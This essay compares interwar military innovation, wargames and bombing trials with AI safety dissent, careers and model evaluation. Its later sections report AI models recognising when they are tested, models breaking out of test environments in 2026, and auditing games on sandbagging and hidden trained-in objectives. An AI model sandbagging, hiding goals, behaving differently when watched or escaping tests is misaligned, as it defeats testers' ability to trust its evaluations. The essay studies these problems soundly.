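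Horwood and Price conclude that Mitchell had nothing to teach the Navy by the time of the trials. They rely heavily on the Navy's own papers and set out to restore its reputation, so a reader might discount their praise a little. But Sims testified months before Mitchell's crews sank anything, and that timing is harder to dispute.

Mitchell more plausibly influenced the Navy's organisation. Congress created Moffett's bureau during the dispute, and at one point seemed likely to force carriers on the Navy. The 1926 law followed from the report of the Morrow Board, which Coolidge had appointed amid the uproar over Mitchell's accusations. Admirals who feared losing their aircraft to a separate air force had good reason to treat their aviators well. Mitchell therefore probably strengthened Moffett's position, although he wanted the opposite. Posen could fairly count this as a maverick alarming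 politicians into action, but the remedy they adopted came largely from insiders.

Sims's career shows that a dissenter can succeed if he finds a strong enough patron. In 1901, as a junior officer, he bypassed his superiors and wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt about the Navy's poor gunnery. Roosevelt had him put in charge of target practice, and he rose to admiral. In 1925, after he had retired, his testimony at Mitchell's court martial embarrassed the Navy.

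Mitchell also left followers, including Henry Arnold, who had testified for him. Arnold kept lobbying for a separate air force after the trial, and the Army sent him to a cavalry post in Kansas. He stayed in the service and commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. Mitchell's defeat ended his career, but he continued to have influence through officers who had kept their jobs.

### The advocates of armour and their memoirs

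The best-known British advocates of armour had less success inside their army. J. F. C. Fuller had been the Tank Corps' chief planner in the First World War, and in 1926 he became military assistant to the head of the army, George Milne. The next year the army offered him command of the brigade that would include its experimental mechanised force. He objected to the post's conditions, which included running a garrison, and turned it down. He became a major-general in 1930, but the army offered him no other command he would accept, and he retired in 1933. Joining the British Union of Fascists also hurt his prospects.

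Basil Liddell Hart left the army as a captain in the 1920s and became a military journalist. From 1937 to 1938 he unofficially advised Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war minister. Their partnership fit the pattern in Posen's theory, a dissenter with a minister's support, but it lasted only about a year, and many generals resented taking advice from a retired captain.

Percy Hobart stayed in the army and rose further. He took command of Britain's first permanent tank brigade in 1934, and in 1938 he went to Egypt to form the division that became the 7th Armoured. His superiors there removed him in late 1939. He was a corporal in the Home Guard, a volunteer defence force, when Winston Churchill had him recalled, and he later commanded the specialised tanks that landed in Normandy.

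Britain had the speciality that Rosen's theory requires, because the Royal Tank Corps had been a permanent part of the army since 1923. The corps gave tank officers a career but did not guarantee them the larger commands. When the army formed its first mobile division in 1937, it gave command to Alan Brooke, an artilleryman, as a compromise between those who wanted a cavalry officer and those who wanted a tank specialist.

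Heinz Guderian had a better patron in Oswald Lutz, who ran the German army's motorised troops and protected officers working on armour. Guderian became Lutz's chief of staff in 1931. When Germany formed its first three panzer divisions in 1935, he received one while still a colonel. Readers of his memoir, *Panzer Leader*, could easily miss how much he owed to Lutz, because Guderian put himself at the centre of the story and portrayed several of his seniors as obstacles.

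The English edition also has a paragraph, absent from the German edition, that credits Liddell Hart with inspiring German armoured doctrine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer showed in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988) that Liddell Hart had asked Guderian to add such a passage. German officers did read British writers and follow British exercises closely, so the British had some influence. But for years Liddell Hart himself was the source of some of the public evidence for his share of it.

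### Mavericks who were wrong

Famous mavericks are also a biased sample, because historians write mostly about those whom events proved right. Suppose that a hundred officers oppose their service's doctrine and only ten of them are right. If historians write about eight of those ten and two of the other ninety, then 80 per cent of the mavericks in the books were right, compared with 10 per cent of all mavericks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the real bias is.

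Advice to armed forces about innovation often draws only on successes. In *Leading Military Innovation, Past and Present*, Augier and Hughes urge senior leaders to protect "disruptive thinkers" and keep them free of paperwork. They want the Navy and Marines to foster more officers like Arleigh Burke, who backed the submarine-launched Polaris missile, Hyman Rickover, who developed its submarine, and the Marine general Al Gray. All three succeeded. Augier and Hughes accept that innovative thinkers will sometimes be wrong, and that an organisation of innovators alone would have nobody to put their ideas into practice. But they list no protected officers whose ideas failed, so their examples cannot show how often protecting such officers works.

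Even Mitchell's reputation depends on which of his claims people remember. He was right that aircraft could sink battleships, but probably wrong to want the Navy's aircraft in a separate air force, since Britain had made that change and its naval aviation, which Sims considered far ahead in 1921, had fallen behind by 1940. A patron who backed Mitchell in full would have supported the separate air force too.

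### The resignations of 2026

AI companies also had public dissenters in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

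Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. He was not on a company safety team. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

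Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that competitive pressure would later lead companies to do things like skip steps in oversight.

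Coxon said it was now "just a daily fact" of the work that models know when someone is testing them and think about it. If so, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Mills does not report Coxon proposing a fix.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave the fullest reply. He agreed with Coxon and personally estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

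Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important members of Anthropic's current staff publicly endorsed the warning, which was new. Arnold's posting to Kansas suggests how the interwar Army treated serving officers who sided with a dissenter.

David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, was closer to the testing. He had spent three and a half years at the company and was responsible for the safety reports behind twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, which is the company's equivalent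 of a military manual.

Robinson's criticism was also more specific than Coxon's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and then improving safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He blamed the way the company worked, and a week later he repeated that its "culture is broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

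According to 新智元, Robinson had never, to his knowledge, met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He recommended borrowing methods from those industries. He also wanted scientists to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before anyone builds much stronger models. He thought the push for safety would have to come from outside the AI companies.

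OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news organisations reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that the report it relied on did not connect the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, wrote a letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and admitted that they had far more information and resources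 than the public.

Bengio was also recruiting when he gave this warning, which does not refute his argument but did give him a reason to want them available. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

The usual case for staying in a post depends on who would otherwise fill it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, shares many of his fears but stayed.

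Some people concerned about safety have moved in the opposite direction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had led research into the potential impact of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's models. A person in that job can influence a model while it is being built, which an outside critic usually cannot do.

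The interwar evidence gives some support to staying, since Moffett and Lutz achieved their results from inside the military. But both men controlled money or appointments. A safety researcher whose advice managers may ignore is more like a British tank officer, who had a recognised speciality but little say over the larger formations. Whether to stay therefore depends partly on how much authority the job carries, and people outside the company can seldom judge that.

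People who leave a company and criticise it publicly may also help those who stay. If the criticism makes the company's leaders afraid of regulation, they may give their safety team more of what it asks for, much as the Navy had reason to favour its aviators while Mitchell was threatening to take them away. But if the most worried people keep leaving, the company will choose its next safety leaders from those who are less worried. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

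### Careers in safety institutes and companies

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They consider these technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Several of AISI's early leaders came from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

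It is much harder to find out how long such people stay, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri give no figures and AISI does not seem to publish any. This matters because Rosen's mechanism works only if specialists stay long enough to gain senior posts. If most testers leave after two years, even an institute with excellent staff may lose what they have learned about its tests. Testers who hope to work for a developer later might also hesitate to annoy one, although no public evidence shows that this has happened.

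Individual moves are easier to trace. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, because he thought the public could not see what was happening inside the companies. He wants them to report more incidents and near-misses, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet their own safety frameworks. These cases show that people can move between companies, institutes and nonprofits, but they are too few to show how common such moves are.

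The equivalent of commanding a carrier would be a post with power over releases. Institutes cannot offer such a post because they only advise, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI cannot even compel a company to share a model. Inside companies, executives have mostly held these posts. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. In 2024 Anthropic put its co-founder Jared Kaplan in charge of applying its framework. Kaplan is a distinguished researcher, but he did not rise through a career in evaluation.

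Paul Christiano is the clearest exception. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. 新智元 reports that in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. His route resembles the one Rosen describes, except that he moved between organisations instead of rising within one. He is a single case, though, and a developer could appoint one respected evaluator without opening a career path for other evaluators.

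A rule that whoever approves a release must have worked on evaluations would closely resemble the 1926 law. No major developer seems to have adopted one. Executives might respond to such a rule by taking a short qualification to keep their authority, as senior officers did with the observers' course. That might still be worthwhile, because they would at least learn how the tests can fail.

### Changes that followed dissent

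No publicly recorded change in evaluation practice can yet be traced to a named dissenter. This is weak evidence that dissenters have had no effect, because companies rarely publish their internal arguments and have little reason to credit a critic. The 2026 resignations are also only a few months old.

Coxon's posts affected public debate. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew when the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already changed their practice before he resigned. During the summer, after their models broke out of test environments, both companies paused some evaluations and promised more monitoring.

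Robinson can be linked by name to a change in practice because he led the drafting of OpenAI's framework. But he did that work as an insider, before his public dissent, so any influence he had on the company's rules before October 2026 supports Rosen's view more than Posen's.

The best-documented success for dissenters at an AI company was a change in employment terms. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his equity by refusing. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from them. Departing staff could speak more freely about the company's tests, but the tests stayed the same.

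Another case from that spring is more ambiguous. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Within two weeks OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee that Christiano has now joined. The timing suggests a connection, but in the same announcement OpenAI said it had begun training its next flagship model, which would have been a reason to create the committee anyway.

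## Wargames and exercises

A military service at peace needs a way to find out whether those who dissent from its doctrine are right. Between the world wars, the US Navy used wargames and exercises. In a wargame, people make opposing decisions in a simulated conflict under agreed rules, while an exercise uses real forces. The Navy played its games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and from 1923 to 1940 it held a large annual exercise at sea, called a Fleet Problem. It used each method to study questions raised by the other, and so learned a good deal about aircraft carriers before it had many of them.

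### Sims and the game floor

William Sims reopened the Naval War College in 1919. In February 1921, when the US Navy did not yet have a carrier, a congressional committee asked him whether other officers shared his high opinion of aircraft. He would not guess. Horwood and Price describe his plan to divide his students in two, giving one side the fleet with more carriers and the other the battleship fleet. Once the students had settled the rules and played the battle, he said, he could tell the committee which kind of ship most of them favoured.

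A game's result depended heavily on its rules, so the Naval War College worked hard on them. Students fought battles with model ships on a large floor and campaigns on charts. The staff based each model's speed, strength and gun power on the real ship, and updated the figures as information came in. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, adds that the College corresponded regularly with aviators and with Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics. The United States was always Blue, Japan Orange and Britain Red. Haffa and Patton (1998), in *Gaming the "System of Systems"*, count more than 300 interwar games in the College's archives.

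Games and exercises had different weaknesses. A game could cover months of war across the whole Pacific, and a student could lose a fleet without hurting anyone. But its results depended on guesses about weapons that few people had used in battle. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a study of all the surviving games from the Naval War College's senior course, notes that the players never found a realistic way to model combat between aircraft.

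A Fleet Problem showed what real crews could do with real ships. But it was expensive, so the organisers had to make sure the two sides met, which removed much of the difficulty of finding an enemy in a large ocean. Commanders could not risk night attacks. The Japanese also listened to the fleet's radio messages and sometimes worked out parts of American war plans from them.

### The convoy game of 1924

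In January and February 1924 the College played a game in which Blue had to bring a supply convoy from Guam to the Philippines and Orange had to stop it. Each side had one carrier, and Blue also had fighters on its 19 tankers. Nobody had designed the game to test carriers. Orange planned mainly to attack the convoy with torpedoes at night, and Friedman thinks it likely that none of the players was a pilot. Yet both commanders decided that they needed control of the air before they could do anything else, and each made the other's carrier a main target.

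Blue protected its carrier by keeping dozens of fighters in the air. They drove off several attacks, but they had to land to refuel, and the carrier could not take them back quickly enough. After one attack, 17 of them ran out of fuel and came down in the sea. Blue's bombers later dropped 66 bombs on the Orange carrier and hit it eight times, destroying its flight deck. Under the rules of the time, only a shipyard could repair such damage, so the ship could no longer operate aircraft, and those already in the air had nowhere to land.

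Captain Harris Laning, who ran the College's tactics department, concluded that a fleet crossing the Pacific would have to take a very large number of aircraft because it could not easily replace its losses. Joseph Reeves, a captain whose student thesis was about battleship gunnery, almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft. He soon succeeded Laning as head of tactics.

### The size of a single strike

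Players also came to value the number of aircraft a carrier could launch at once. An invented example shows why. Suppose two carriers, one with 14 bombers and the other with 42, find each other at the same moment and launch all their bombers. Neither side has fighters. Each bomber has a one-in-ten chance of scoring a hit, a little below the rate in the 1924 attack, and three hits wreck a flight deck.

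| | 14 bombers | 42 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hits | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Chance of at least three hits | 16% | 80% |

A carrier with 42 bombers is five times as likely to wreck the enemy's deck as a carrier with 14. The smaller air group cannot make up the difference by attacking three times, because a carrier with a wrecked deck cannot launch again. The carrier with 42 bombers wrecks its opponent's deck and keeps its own in about 68 per cent of these exchanges, compared with about 3 per cent for the carrier with 14.

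The same arithmetic favours spreading aircraft over several ships. If the 42 bombers flew from three carriers, an enemy with 42 of its own would have to send 14 against each. It would have a 16 per cent chance of wrecking a given deck and less than a 1 per cent chance of wrecking all three.

In a 1925 game, Blue had two large carriers and Red had six smaller ones. The two sides had about the same number of aircraft in total. Red wrecked both of Blue's flight decks and won control of the air. Friedman writes that Blue put four of the six Red carriers out of action, while Horwood and Price write that all six kept operating. In both accounts, Red still had usable flight decks and Blue had none, and the College's staff recommended building several smaller carriers.

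### Reeves and the *Langley*

In September 1925 Reeves took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft squadrons. He commanded the aircraft of the *Langley*, the Navy's only carrier, but not the ship itself, though Van Tol calls him its captain. The *Langley* was a converted coal ship with eight aircraft assigned to it, and Reeves wanted it to operate many more.

A carrier can operate only as many aircraft as it can land before they run out of fuel. On the *Langley*, the crew at first took each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one landed. In December 1925 they needed 35 minutes to recover and stow ten aircraft, and that was considered excellent. Under Reeves they began pushing each aircraft to the front of the flight deck instead. A wire barrier behind the parked aircraft protected them from any landing aircraft that failed to stop. After the last landing, the crew rolled all the aircraft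 to the back of the deck, ready to take off again. By August 1926 they could land one every 90 seconds.

The new method was more dangerous than landing on an open deck, and the pilots resented hearing about it from Reeves, who could not fly. He persisted because he thought the extra striking power was worth the risk.

Accounts differ on how many aircraft Reeves added to the *Langley*. Some say the ship carried as many as 42. Friedman documents a rise from eight to 14, after which Reeves expected to reach 28, and reproduces a March 1930 photograph with 24 aircraft on deck. On this evidence, Reeves probably tripled the ship's air group.

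The College then changed its rules, which had allowed one landing every two minutes. In the 1929 rules, crews moved aircraft forward after landing, as on the *Langley*, and the 1933 rules cut the interval to half a minute. A game had exposed a problem, a crew had tried a solution at sea, and the College used the result to change the rules of later games.

The first step in this loop is partly an inference. No record survives of what Reeves thought about the two games, so nobody can prove that the fighters lost in 1924 gave him the idea of faster landings. But he had probably commanded those fighters, and he started work on the idea within months of leaving the College.

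### Fleet Problem IX

The large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* joined the fleet in time for Fleet Problem IX in January 1929. The *Saratoga* belonged to the side attacking the Panama Canal. It left the slow battleships behind, approached with a single cruiser as escort, and launched its aircraft at the canal. The attack surprised the defenders, who had more fighters. But umpires ruled the *Saratoga* sunk three times later that day, so admirals who doubted that carriers could operate alone could also cite the exercise as evidence.

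The raid cast doubt on some of the College's advice. In 1927 its president, William Pratt, had used evidence from the games to argue that the Navy needed as many aircraft at sea as possible. That reasoning shaped the *Ranger*, a small carrier whose designers gave up speed and armour to fit more aircraft. Its top speed was 29.6 knots, compared with about 33 for the *Saratoga*. Speed looked much more valuable after the raid, and according to Friedman nobody liked the *Ranger* by 1931, when it was still unfinished.

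Van Tol points out that a Navy board had recommended five ships of this type in 1927. Had the Navy built them all, it would have used up its treaty allowance on carriers it no longer wanted. The games had contributed to a mistake, which the Navy caught because it built one ship first and kept testing. The College helped correct the mistake in 1931, when Laning, by then its president, used evidence from games and the fleet to argue for faster and better-protected ships. The next two carriers, the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, had both qualities.

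Later carriers also kept one good feature of the *Ranger*, a light flight deck built on top of the hull, which crews could patch at sea. Wrecked flight decks had decided so many games that Forrest Sherman, an officer at the College, asked in 1926 for a deck that a crew could repair quickly. In 1937 the College changed its rules to allow such repairs. During 1942, when the Navy had very few carriers in the Pacific, these repairs helped to keep the *Enterprise* in action.

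### Whether gaming was decisive

Friedman argues that gaming made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the Navy's transformation between the wars. He credits it with influencing carriers and changing the plan for a war against Japan. The Navy had intended to sail more or less directly to the Philippines. After a disastrous result in a 1933 game, it began planning to capture island bases along the way, as it eventually did. He also thinks the games explain how officers with no flight training, such as Raymond Spruance, could command carriers well. In 1941 all but one of the admirals leading the fleet's combat formations had attended the College.

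The most famous praise for the games came from Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific. He said in 1960 that nothing in the war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks at the end. His statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an officer looking back over hundreds of games could find one that resembled almost any battle, and Nimitz was remembering games he had played nearly forty years earlier.

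Players in the games also rehearsed a kind of battle that the Navy hardly fought. In the 1925 game, control of the air mattered mostly because aircraft could direct the battleships' guns. The College still treated battleships as the core of the fleet in 1941. Friedman argues that this was reasonable, since carrier aircraft in 1939 had not shown that they could sink modern battleships in the open sea. He is probably right, but that also means the games had not revealed how the balance between battleships and carriers would shift. The games largely left out a submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which became an important part of the real war. Players also made good use of a flight-deck cruiser, which the Navy never built.

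The College depended on a patron as much as any maverick did, and its influence did not last either. That influence was greatest from 1930 to 1934, and Pratt was the Navy's professional head for most of that time. After he retired, the Navy moved the College out of the office that ran operations and into the education system. The College never again cited evidence from games in its advice on ships. Friedman argues, however, that the Navy had already made the most important decisions by then.

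Other historians give more weight to what happened after 1941. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944, after years of trial and error. He also found no record of games at Newport in the 1930s about larger carrier forces. Friedman's later research partly fills that gap by describing games from 1931 and 1932 with five carriers on one side. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that earlier accounts of the Navy's fast carrier forces stressed American shipbuilding and superior aircraft. Games could not supply either, though they could help the Navy decide what to build. "Perhaps decisive" therefore seems too strong for the war as a whole, but there is a good case that gaming shaped how American carriers worked.

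The Navy also had unusually good conditions for wargaming. Haffa and Patton, drawing on Friedman, argue that games are useful when their assumptions stay stable for a long time, and the Navy prepared for the same war against Japan for two decades. They add that someone must check the results in real exercises. The US Army Air Corps had too few aircraft to properly test its belief that bomber formations could defend themselves.

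### Britain and Japan

For most of the interwar period the Royal Navy had more carrier tonnage than the US Navy but operated far fewer aircraft. Its airmen belonged to the Royal Air Force, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon* notes that the Fleet Air Arm, which flew from the carriers, did not return to the Navy until 1937. According to van Tol, the air force consistently opposed larger carrier air groups because any aircraft for the fleet came out of its own share.

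British officers also played fewer games. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman writes that students at the Royal Naval College in the 1930s heard one lecture on the Fleet Air Arm and played one game, at the end of the course. He treats Britain as evidence of what happens to a navy that neglects gaming. But the Royal Navy also had old carriers it could not afford to replace, and it designed its new ones for European waters, where they would face land-based bombers. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much the Royal Navy would have gained from playing more games.

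Japan is a harder case for Friedman, because its navy gamed a great deal. Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes a 1927 Japanese game in which two carriers attacked Pearl Harbor. They did little damage, and observers called their commander rash. In the autumn of 1941, the navy used another series of games to prepare the real attack with six carriers. Japan therefore also learned to use carriers partly through games.

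Friedman argues that the Japanese navy used its games to prepare for a single great battle, while the Americans played whole campaigns and saw how quickly a long war would use up aircraft and pilots. The US Navy set up programmes to train large reserves of pilots, but Japan did not.

Some Japanese officers also thought their games were biased. Vice Admiral Hansaku Yoshioka, who took part in the Pearl Harbor games, said after the war that the umpires had favoured Japan. In a game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, umpires ruled that land-based American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the loss to one and let the other carrier take part in the next stage.

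Writers on wargaming often use Ugaki's decision as a cautionary example, but Wong reports that the wargaming expert Peter Perla defends it. In the real battle, American B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carriers several times and never hit them, so Ugaki's correction was not absurd. Perla thinks the planners made a worse mistake afterwards, when they ignored the possibility of an American ambush from the north. The game had raised that possibility, and Ugaki himself had repeated the warning.

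A game also needs someone who can play the enemy convincingly. Minoru Genda, who helped plan the Pearl Harbor attack, complained that the officer playing the American commander in the Midway wargame had not behaved like an American. The Germans did better before they invaded France in 1940. Ulrich Liss, an intelligence officer who specialised in Western armies, played the French commander and reacted slowly to an attack through the Ardennes, as the real French command later did.

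### Tabletop exercises about AI

Most games about AI are tabletop exercises, in which a small group plays government and company leaders and talks through a developing situation. They resemble the College's campaign games more than its battle games, because the players make strategic decisions and do not test any AI system.

The game *Intelligence Rising*, developed by researchers including Shahar Avin at the University of Cambridge, has one of the longest published records. Players lead countries and technology companies that are competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. Races between players tended to reduce stability, and cybersecurity repeatedly became important. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The evidence consists largely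 of the recollections and notes of the games' facilitators, some of whom had also designed the game.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. One player usually plays the AI systems. The exercises helped the group work out how governments and companies might respond to one another, but *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a report of the games' results.

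The research organisation RAND has run a series of exercises called *Infinite Potential*, in which players act as senior American national security officials. In one scenario, they faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile state, criminals or an AI system was responsible, and they found it hard to choose a response until they knew the source. A safety institute could learn from this, because governments would probably ask its staff to help identify the source.

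All three have probably taught their players something, as the College's games taught cruiser officers about aircraft. But no safety institute or developer seems to have publicly credited any of them with a change in how it tests models. The designers have to assume how quickly AI will improve and how a dangerous system would behave, and they have no counterpart to the Fleet Problems, no regular exercise with real systems to correct those assumptions. Designers with strong views about AI could build their conclusions into the rules without noticing, much as Yoshioka thought the Japanese umpires had done.

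### AISI's auditing game

The game in AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) comes closer to the battles at Newport, because both sides worked with real models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. A model that sandbagged could make a dangerous skill look weak, and testers might then advise that it was safe to release.

One team prepared five models and made some of them underperform. A second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the ordinary ones.

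The result gives testers serious reason to be careful when interpreting low scores. But people had trained these models to underperform, and a model that began to do so on its own might be easier or harder to catch. Five models are also too few to establish how often any method would fail, so the result, like the convoy game, is more useful for finding a problem than for measuring its size.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a related game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams found it. Anthropic later built AI agents to do similar auditing, tried them on the same model, and used such agents when it assessed its Claude 4 models. This covers much of the Navy's loop, but it happened inside a company that chose both the game and the models.

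AISI also has most of the parts of this loop. It has run an auditing game with opposing teams, and it tests real models before and after their release. It has also revised its view of computing budgets after seeing how much they affected the results of cyber tests. But no public record connects these parts the way landing times connected the College to the *Langley*. To complete the loop, AISI would have to change a rule for testing real models because of the auditing game, find out how well the new rule worked, and use what it learned to design the next game. Neither AISI nor any other safety institute seems to have published an example of this.

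AISI may have done some of this privately, since it does not publish all its methods. It also reported the game only a year ago, while the College took three or four years to write the lessons of the *Langley* into its rules. The Navy could wait that long because the ships and the likely enemy changed slowly. If AISI took as long, most of the models in its first game would be out of date. The Navy also owned the *Langley* and could order its crew to try a new method, whereas AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

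## Trials, test conditions and measurement error

A wargame depends on its designers' guesses about weapons. A trial with real bombs and a real ship replaces some of those guesses with measurements, which is why both the US Navy and its critics wanted trials in 1920 and 1921. But the planners of a trial still have to choose the target, the weapon and the rules, and these choices can largely determine the result.

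### The *Indiana* and the German ships

In the autumn of 1920 the Navy tested bombs on the *Indiana*, a retired battleship, in Chesapeake Bay. Aircraft dropped dummy bombs to show how often they would hit, and the Navy separately set off explosive charges on and around the ship to show how much damage a real bomb would do. Horwood and Price point out that the charges were heavier than any bomb an aircraft could then carry from a ship, so in one respect the test favoured the bomber. They add that the hit rate impressed the Navy. Even so, Captain William Leahy, the Navy's director of gunnery, concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it out of action.

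Billy Mitchell said the test was so artificial that it amounted to deliberate deceit. The Navy's delay in publishing its results helped his case. According to a 1921 newspaper reproduced by NavSource, the Navy published them only after Mitchell had drawn attention to the tests in Congress.

Mitchell got new trials in June and July 1921, in which live bombs were dropped on captured German ships before an audience. The figures below come mainly from HistoryCentral and, for the *Iowa*, from the warship blog Naval Gazing (2019).

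| Target | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *U-117*, submarine | 12 bombs from Navy flying boats | Sank |
| *Iowa*, old American battleship under radio control, moving at 6 knots | 85 practice bombs | A handful of hits |
| *G-102*, destroyer | Army fighters, then bombers | Sank |
| *Frankfurt*, light cruiser | 74 bombs from Army and Navy aircraft | Sank |
| *Ostfriesland*, battleship | 52 bombs on the first day, 11 larger ones on the second | Sank |

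On the second day Mitchell's crews attacked the *Ostfriesland* with 2,000-pound bombs. Accounts differ on whether the crews dropped six or seven and whether one glanced off the side, but agree that bombs bursting in the water did the fatal damage by opening the hull. The ship sank 22 minutes after the first of these bombs fell, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021).

The two services had agreed on rules beforehand. The Wisconsin Veterans Museum's *The Admirals Wept* says they limited bomb size and tactics, and that naval parties were to board each ship after a certain number of hits to inspect the damage. Mitchell's crews kept bombing the *Ostfriesland* past the agreed point, so the inspectors lost their evidence when the ship sank. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* adds that the planned tests of armour-piercing bombs never took place.

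### Why both sides could claim the result

Mitchell had said that aircraft could sink a battleship, and they did. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008) still calls the sinking a demonstration of airpower's superiority.

In Naval History and Heritage Command's *An Account of the Bombing*, a naval writer explains that the Navy already knew an aircraft could sink any ship by bombing it persistently, and had wanted to learn which bombs worked best and how many it would take. The joint Army and Navy report pointed out that the targets could not manoeuvre, fire back or repair damage. According to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921), the report concluded that the battleship remained the nation's chief defence at sea, but that air services were essential too. Mitchell answered that the rules had restricted his crews more than anyone else.

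To sink a battleship in war, aircraft had to find it, get past its guns and any fighters, hit it or come very close, and do fatal damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step had an even chance of success. The whole attack would then succeed about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). In a trial against a stationary, undefended ship at a known position, the first three steps become nearly certain, and the success rate rises to about 50 per cent. Mitchell could therefore be right about the last step while the Navy was right to doubt the whole attack.

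The *Iowa* trial came closer to testing the other steps. Aircraft found the ship in just under two hours in an area of about 25,000 square miles, which was encouraging for the airmen. They then mostly missed it, even though it was moving at only 6 knots. Many of the misses fell around the bow, which suggested that the crews had overestimated the ship's speed and could correct their aim. This was probably the more useful trial, but it gave newspapers no sinking battleship to report. It was also a better guide to the B-17s' failure at Midway. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* while both were moving and firing back, but mostly with torpedoes, which the 1921 trials had left out.

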